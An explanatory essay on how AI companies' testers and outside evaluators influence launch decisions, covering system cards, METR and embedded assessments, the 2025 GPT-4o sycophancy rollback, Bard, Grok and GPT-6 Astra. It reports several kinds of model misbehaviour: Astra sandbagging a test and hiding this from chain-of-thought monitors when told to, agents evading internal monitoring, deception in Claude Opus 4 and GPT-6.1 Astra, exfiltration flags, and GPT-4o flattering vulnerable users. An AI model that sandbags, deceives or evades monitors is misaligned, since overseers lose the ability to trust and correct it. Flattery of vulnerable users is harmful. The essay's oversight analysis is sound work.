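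Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The decision was therefore at the executives' discretion, and a tester who wanted another model restricted could not cite it as a rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later included the delay to Mythos in a list of safety choices that had cost the company commercially. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprinted the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that the choices were costly but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

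According to the system card, Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before making an early version of the model widely available to staff, the first time it had done so. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. A day is not long to look for behaviour that may appear only in rare situations, but the review gave research safety staff a chance to object before their colleagues had the model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its review process before internal deployment, so such reviews seem to have become regular practice.

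In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most customers because of its hacking ability. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This suggests that Anthropic's main objection in April was to releasing that ability without adequate safeguards.

### What OpenAI required before releasing Astra

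OpenAI's experts tested Astra on real software. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a browser. The experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to attack the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also found a way, within 12 hours, to gain higher privileges on a well-protected operating system.

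Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Given this uncertainty, OpenAI took the more cautious option and rated Astra Critical.

The rating required OpenAI to protect against attackers using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it worked on these protections. It trained Astra to refuse more jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. In tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for high-risk accounts, added monitoring that could stop a suspicious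 task, and initially limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

For staff use, OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of Astra, tightened access to them and monitored all work in which the model used tools. A version had to pass certain alignment tests before staff could use it, and OpenAI limited access for an initial period even after it passed. These tests gave research safety staff a way to block a deployment, but in its section on internal use, OpenAI did not give a pass mark or report whether any version had failed.

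The framework required OpenAI to do more work before launch, which took time. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. A staff member who thought the safeguards needed another month would have had to persuade the leadership.

### Problems that companies disclosed and released anyway

One finding about Astra might have justified a longer wait. OpenAI uses monitors to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from the monitors. A monitor given only the chain of thought detected fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thought it would probably be unable to detect this reliably if Astra tried it without being asked.

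The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring. In one test, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute did not have time to finish testing Astra's behavior as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about whether Astra would avoid monitoring in practice.

OpenAI released the model and promised to keep investigating. It had some good reasons to release it. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers had told Astra to misbehave, and Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. When Astra attacked a decoy system, a monitor that could see its actions as well as its reasoning caught it every time. But OpenAI was relying on monitoring as one safeguard for the release, and this finding weakened that safeguard. A tester could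 reasonably have argued for waiting, and the passage on sign-off does not indicate whether anyone did.

OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later in September. In a simulation of coding work by OpenAI's staff, GPT-6 Sol received 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but less serious flags for exfiltration (moving data out without permission) increased. OpenAI disclosed the increase and used the same safeguards as for the earlier models.

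The table groups the main findings for these releases. Where the second column gives only a company's name, the company describes the decision as its own.

| Model | Sign-off as published | Main findings | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Evaluators outside the development team inform the decision | Cyber ability reached an early-warning level | Disclosed, with plans for more frequent tests |
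| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Frequent deception in an early version; possible help with weapons | Blocked the early version; added safeguards for weapons |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Leap in hacking ability | Blocked general release |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Hacking ability of the same class | Added safeguards |
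| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Safety Advisory Group recommended, leadership decided; no individuals named | Dangerous cyber and biological abilities; harder to monitor | Added safeguards for the abilities; disclosed the monitoring problem |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | OpenAI; safety summary names no committee | Dangerous cyber and biological abilities; more exfiltration flags for Sol | Added safeguards for the abilities; disclosed the flags |

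Of these nine findings, four led to added safeguards, three to disclosure alone and two to a block. The sample is small and includes only the most important findings. If it included every poor test score in the system cards, disclosure alone would probably be by far the most common outcome.

The true number of blocks is also probably higher, because companies mostly write system cards for models they have decided to release. If a tester's objection ends a project, there may be no card to record it. OpenAI reportedly shelved one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Records are incomplete even for released models. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies adopt system cards and similar documents unevenly, and that most do not systematically list ways of misusing a model.

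The company also writes the card after making its decision, which gives it a reason to present the evidence as supporting the launch. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available. OpenAI published Astra's card on launch day, then added a warning six days later that an absence of failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores, which were wrong because of a configuration error. Both changes are welcome, but they came too late for anyone to use in arguing about the launch.

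### METR's review of Anthropic's judgement

Risk reports can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers an unreleased model, called only Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than the strongest model Anthropic had released at the time. The report also discloses embarrassing mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and failing to monitor unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

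Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in February, though it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating. It argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the misalignment it knew about would probably cause little harm. It thought it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere. It also thought its safeguards had a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe if a model tried to cause one.

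Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

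If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do much damage, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions while the company reviewed their work. But the review came out in October and covered models that existed in July, so the reviewers' doubts could not have affected earlier decisions to release those models or let staff use them.

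METR has had more influence on what Anthropic writes. In March, about a month after Claude Opus 4.6 was released, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a report on the model. METR found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

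In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but disagreed about Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which it thought the models might plausibly have crossed. Such a dispute can matter more to a launch than one over how to describe the overall risk, because companies attach duties to thresholds.

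METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Later, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR reported in October that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid this monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as Astra, though the researchers had no power to require this.

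### What outside evaluators can do when they disagree

Evaluators can check more of a company's claims when they work inside it, and Anthropic and OpenAI began allowing this in late 2026. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

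A company can still remove confidential information from an outside assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell that the public argument is incomplete, but they cannot check the missing part.

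OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced embedded assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the dispute process most fully. Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. If OpenAI refuses access or asks for a redaction that Transluce disagrees with, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

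Transluce controls the arguments in its report and will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, but the committee will receive the full version. This could affect a launch because the board can overrule the chief executive. However, the published terms don't let Transluce delay a release while the directors read the report.

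Apollo Research's team of six will be embedded at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

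This rule affects staff who disagree with a launch. Suppose a tester told Apollo that a manager had ignored a failed test. Apollo could look for the test result, but it might have no independent way to prove what the manager had said. If OpenAI declined to confirm the conversation, the public would learn only that Apollo had asked for confirmation and not received it. NPR quoted Sydney Von Arx as saying that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

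The four groups also have different jobs. Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's plan, under which METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who can use its findings to improve safety. OpenAI has described outside testing as one source of evidence for its deployment decisions and wrote that this testing had shaped some of them.

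Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. OpenAI could still stop their release. If Transluce found a serious problem in one before launch, it could warn the company and the committee but not the public.

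## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: a company's own account of overruling its testers

AI companies rarely publish disagreements among their own staff about a launch. OpenAI did so on 2 May 2025, in a post-mortem on an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Some expert testers had doubts about the update, but users in a trial liked it, and the company released it. OpenAI described the release as "the wrong call" and withdrew the update within days.

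### How the review worked

OpenAI put an update to ChatGPT through several checks before launch. Offline evaluations, which test a model on a fixed set of messages, gave OpenAI a rough idea of how useful people would find it. Expert testers also did "vibe checks", judging the model's behaviour partly against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and partly by their own taste. OpenAI also ran safety tests and a small A/B test.

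| Check | What OpenAI looked for | Effect on the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Skill at maths, coding and chat; personality; usefulness | Informed the decision |
| Expert spot checks ("vibe checks") | Problems that scores and user data might miss | Informed the decision |
| Safety tests for misuse | Direct harm by a malicious user | Mostly launch-blocking |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mostly tracked progress |
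| Questions about suicide or health | Poor answers in high-stakes situations | Not stated |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage | Informed the decision |

OpenAI had tests that could block a launch if the model would help a criminal, but it had none for flattery, so testers worried about flattery had no failed test to point to. Its researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet turned that work into launch tests.

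OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group. The Preparedness Framework didn't cover most small updates, so the testers probably had no formal body to take their objection to.

### Why users liked a more flattering model

Reinforcement learning scores a chat model's replies with several reward signals and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them.

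In an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes combined. Besides the new reward, the update included changes to memory (ChatGPT's use of earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A simple model shows how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. OpenAI has not published its reward formula, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the main reward subtracts *a* points for each unit of flattery in a reply, while the thumbs-up reward adds *b* points. If the thumbs-up reward has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, one more unit of flattery changes the total by

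*wb* − (1 − *w*)*a*.

Training encourages flattery when this is above zero, which happens when *w* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the threshold is 0.25, so a thumbs-up reward with a weight of 0.2 does not encourage flattery. Suppose another change halves the penalty for flattery, *a*, to 0.5. Without the thumbs-up reward, that change doesn't encourage flattery either, because flattery still lowers the model's score. With both changes, however, the threshold falls to about 0.14, so training encourages flattery at the same weight of 0.2. Staff who tested each change separately would have had no reason to reject either.

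The A/B test was a poor check on this because it also counted thumbs-up ratings. If users reward flattery in the ratings used to train a model, they will probably reward it again in the ratings used to test it. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published before the post-mortem, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short trial would record that a user liked a compliment on their business plan, but would miss it if the compliment misled them for months afterward.

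### What the testers noticed

The testers' impression that the model was "slightly off" was vague, and OpenAI wrote that some of them were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but according to the company, nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the update because of its good scores and user data, or hold it back because of the testers' "subjective flags", as the company called them.

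*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation from November 2025 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), described a more specific warning. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested those with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred a version called HH. OpenAI had mentioned only "usage patterns", but four employees told the reporters that users were also more likely to return to HH daily, a measure that had become important to the product team.

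Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the final "vibe check." A member told the reporters that the team found HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but didn't record it as a formal test finding. The people who decided on the launch may then have received a vaguer warning than the one the testers gave each other. Neither account shows whether this happened, or whether they knew about the Slack discussion and OpenAI described it too mildly.

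Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the team checked the model after the A/B test, while OpenAI's list doesn't make the order clear. If the reporters are right, the testers were objecting to a version that users had already preferred. An earlier objection might have been easier to act on, since engineers still had other candidates.

### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that the model flattered them. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts a more worrying report from a user, that ChatGPT had praised someone who said they had stopped their medication and were hearing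 radio signals through the walls.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took a day. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time.

After events confirmed the testers' warning, OpenAI reversed the newest update and restored a March version known inside the company as GG, which it described as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and Altman had himself written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding.

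Before the April review, the company had also received a warning that its post-mortem left out. In March, Altman and other leaders were sent many puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails alerted the company to the new behaviour.

### Gaps in OpenAI's account

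OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers is credible, because a company has little reason to invent a story in which its testers were right and its managers were wrong. It shows that in April 2025, managers at OpenAI could set aside expert testers' objections to a model's behaviour in favour of user data. The company's first explanation, published a few days earlier, had not mentioned the testers. Without the longer version, outsiders might have thought that everyone at the company had missed the problem.

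The post-mortem attributes the decision only to "we", and omits how many testers objected and whether any asked for a delay. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but not that he made the final decision. Georgetown Law listed these gaps in July 2025, asking who was accountable for authorising the release and what score a model needed to pass. It also noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

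Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy, among other subjects. Any messages from April 2025 that become public could show how clearly the testers made their case, and to whom.

Even a complete account of this one launch couldn't show how often OpenAI overrules its testers, or how often they are right. OpenAI wrote about it because the failure was public and embarrassing. The company had much less reason to explain any earlier case in which testers disliked an update that turned out well, or persuaded managers to drop a bad one.

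### The case for trusting user data

OpenAI's decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. Testers' sense that a model is "slightly off" is a weak reason to cancel weeks of engineering work. Testers are few, they know the Model Spec unusually well, and their tastes may differ from ordinary users'. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend.

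If testers could veto updates, their false alarms could also delay many sound ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers have doubts about 80% of the faulty updates and 40% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 faulty and 36 sound ones. A company that blocked every flagged update would hold up more than four sound updates for each faulty one it stopped. That might still be worthwhile if a faulty update harms vulnerable people and a delay lasts a few days, but the company would need to know its testers' real error rates, and OpenAI hasn't published any. Economists study the same problem in models where an uninformed decision-maker depends on an informed adviser.

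User feedback can also catch problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes an update that used such feedback to fix problems with tone and conversational flow, which "don't always show up in benchmarks".

These are good arguments against letting every uneasy tester cancel a launch, but they are less convincing as a defence of this one, because the testers were worried about a known weakness in the user data. Thumbs-up ratings and daily return rates can rise when a model flatters people, so the agreement between them added little evidence. The testers' judgement was the only evidence in the review that didn't depend on users' immediate approval or on tests that ignored sycophancy.

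OpenAI could also have delayed the update long enough to measure sycophancy directly, without cancelling it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was already working on its own. If a tester's doubt automatically led to a short delay and a targeted test, false alarms would be much less disruptive than under a full veto.

### What OpenAI promised

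OpenAI's most important promise in the post-mortem was to let bad behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression. The company said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that its safety review would cover hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It would also block a launch based on indirect measurements if it couldn't measure a problem perfectly.

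OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to spot checks, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had expected the April update to be subtle and had published few details, so it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

This strengthened the testers' position but didn't give them a veto. OpenAI didn't say who would approve a model's behaviour, how many testers would need to object, or whether an executive could still release the model over their objections.

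### Signs that the process changed

OpenAI soon began measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a new offline test, where lower is better, and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. An A/B test can therefore detect sycophancy if staff examine the replies as well as the ratings.

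These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the training and the tests relied on similar graders, the model may have learned partly to satisfy the grader, much as its predecessor had learned to satisfy users. Human testers would again be a useful independent check.

In October 2025, while working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI created new sets of tests concerning users in distress. By November, its standard pre-launch review included tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who might be experiencing delusions or mania. These tests would catch some of what went wrong in April, though probably not ordinary flattery about a business idea.

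The contents pages of the May and August 2026 system cards for ChatGPT's default models list no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the results, but outsiders can't check. Hallucination has its own section. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the company's hallucination tests as a "sensitive research signal", which resembles their role before the promise, when they mainly tracked progress. The card gives no score at which a model would fail.

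OpenAI seems to have at least partly kept its promise to communicate better. When GPT-5.3 Instant came out in March 2026, VentureBeat could report the model's remaining limitations, including stilted answers in Korean and Japanese.

The clearest signs of blocking are the alignment tests for staff use of GPT-6 Astra and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, neither of which was a routine ChatGPT update. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, linked the cancellation to deception and acting without permission by the model. OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a release. However, neither case involved a chatbot that users liked and testers found too flattering.

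### When user data still outweighed a bad test result

Commercial pressure on ChatGPT's behaviour continued after the promise. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI released several ChatGPT updates in 2026 despite worse results on safety tests. GPT-5.3 Instant scored worse than its predecessor on self-harm, both in single replies and in long simulated conversations. OpenAI released it after a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and promised to investigate why the trial and the earlier tests gave different results. In May, it gave similar reasons for releasing GPT-5.5 Instant, although that model's drop on emotional reliance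 was not statistically significant.

The August update had a larger, statistically significant drop. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the new default model for paying users, scored 0.901 on self-harm in long simulated conversations, down from 0.967 for the June version it replaced. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's safety policy therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI again reported no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. It released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the two results differed.

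The comparison with April 2025 is not exact. This time OpenAI looked for harmful replies in the user trial instead of relying on whether people enjoyed them. It had also made the simulated conversations deliberately difficult, so bad replies were more frequent in them than a typical user would see. The June version had also set an unusually high standard, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on this test than the three earlier versions OpenAI listed.

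But a small trial can easily miss a rare harm. After the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people, too few to reveal a modest change in how the model treated them. When OpenAI reported the self-harm result, it didn't give the size of the August trial or the smallest increase the trial could have detected. A trust and safety tester who wanted to hold back the update could have argued that the simulated conversations were better evidence, because they tested the rare situation many times.

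## Press reports of launches pushed through and launches stopped

OpenAI published its own account of the April 2025 update, but the public learned of most other disputed launches from employees who spoke to reporters. Cancelled launches usually become public because the company confirms or announces them. Press coverage therefore tends to show launches that went ahead over objections or launches that a company held back, and few cases in between.

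### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April, The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their risk evaluation recommended against releasing it. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, removed that recommendation and played down the risks.

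Gennai disputed this. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had left out. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to launch it.

Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google workers and described wider opposition. Employees who tried Bard before launch found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill someone. One called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, in an internal group message that nearly 7,000 people saw.

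Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with added safeguards and disclaimers. If the New York Times account is right, they did so without having to overrule a written recommendation against launch from the product's reviewers, though they might have approved it even if they had read one.

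Google had stricter rules for some harms than for others. Bloomberg reported that Gennai had told colleagues in December 2022 that a product still needed a perfect score on child safety, while 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness. A reviewer with a child-safety finding was therefore in a much stronger position to block a launch than one who had found dangerous diving advice.

Google has reorganised since the events in these reports. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up the Responsible Innovation team, and Google published its first Frontier Safety Framework that May. But the framework would probably not have helped the two reviewers, because it concerns severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.

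### GPT-4o and the one-week safety test

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date the company's leaders had chosen. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper.

OpenAI gave two different replies, according to techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety. Another representative, whom the Post didn't name, admitted that the company had compressed the review into a single week. The representative thought this was long enough to complete the tests but said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

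The replies are compatible, since staff can run every required test in a week if they work long hours. But they lose time to check strange results or follow up on problems the standard tests weren't designed to find. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that staff hadn't had time to double-check their work, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published in August, had rated the model "medium" for persuasion, which was within the limit.

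The safety staff in these reports objected to the schedule; they did not claim to have found a danger that their managers ignored. That objection is harder to win with than a failed test, which lets a tester ask an executive why the company should launch anyway. A tester who has run out of time has only a passing result they don't much trust. Several safety researchers left OpenAI around the time of the launch, though their complaints went beyond this schedule.

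### From months of testing to days

The complaint came up again in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. Eight people familiar with the tests spoke to the newspaper. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released later that month. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

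A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose testers take *m* weeks on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it in any week if they haven't found it already. The chance that they find it within *t* weeks is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

If *m* is eight weeks, testers would find the ability about 96% of the time in six months and about 12% of the time in one week. These figures are illustrative, since real testers look for many abilities at once and find some on the first day.

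OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quotes Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, as saying the company had struck "a good balance". In the model above, software that made the search ten times as fast would raise the chance of success in one week from 12% to about 71%, which is still lower than the chance with six months of slower work. Automation also helps most with dangers someone has already thought of, because a person has to write the test.

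Former staff also complained that OpenAI sometimes ran safety tests on an earlier checkpoint than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were essentially the same. This is probably true in many cases, but testers need time with the final version to confirm it.

The Financial Times did not establish who set the deadlines. Within days of its report, OpenAI revised its safety framework to rely more on tests that could keep up with frequent updates. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, leadership could release a model above that level if it judged the safeguards sufficient, so a high score on a dangerous ability would no longer be enough to stop a launch.

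OpenAI has since taken longer over some models, including GPT-6 Astra, but the UK's AI Security Institute still ran out of time to finish its tests.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, the social network X gave users an easy way to edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by its parent company, xAI. Many users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and some asked for sexualised images of children. Reuters counted 102 attempts on X to put people in bikinis during ten minutes in early January, and Grok fully complied with at least 21 of them.

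The Washington Post reported in February that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. CNN reported that Elon Musk, who ran xAI, had long been unhappy with restrictions on Grok. Neither report shows that Musk personally approved the editing feature over a specific objection, but staff who wanted tighter limits would have known he was likely to disagree.

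xAI answered some reporters' questions with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, and later that he knew of no naked images of minors made by the chatbot. On 9 January, X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said it had blocked Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too.

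By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations. X's safety staff had raised the problem earlier, but the company introduced its own block only after governments became involved. The fix took about two weeks once the company decided to make it, so the company could presumably have done much of the work before launch.

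xAI's safety framework was little help here, because it focused on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Trust and safety staff had no published score for sexual images that Grok could fail.

### Earlier delays for safety work

Companies have also held models back. In June 2024 OpenAI postponed a new voice mode for ChatGPT by about a month. It wanted to make the model better at refusing certain content, but it also cited the user experience and the computing capacity it needed. An outsider can't tell whether the safety work alone would have delayed the launch.

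A year later, OpenAI was preparing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Altman postponed it in June 2025 because of an unexpected research result, and again in July over safety concerns. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that he wanted more tests and a closer look at "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who led the research, pointed out that OpenAI could not withdraw the model after release.

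The testers had an unusually good argument because OpenAI could not recall the model once people had downloaded it. With an ordinary ChatGPT update, a manager can reply that the company will reverse it if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did in April 2025. OpenAI then trained its own copies of the model to misuse its abilities, as an attacker might, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these copies did not reach the "High" level. OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

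The delay to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 was a bigger step, because it affected the company's main product. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, so the question for its testers was what the company had to finish first. Fortune (2026) reports that this work included isolating test environments more strictly so that models could not escape and break into other companies' systems.

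OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but held back some abilities. The standard version refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

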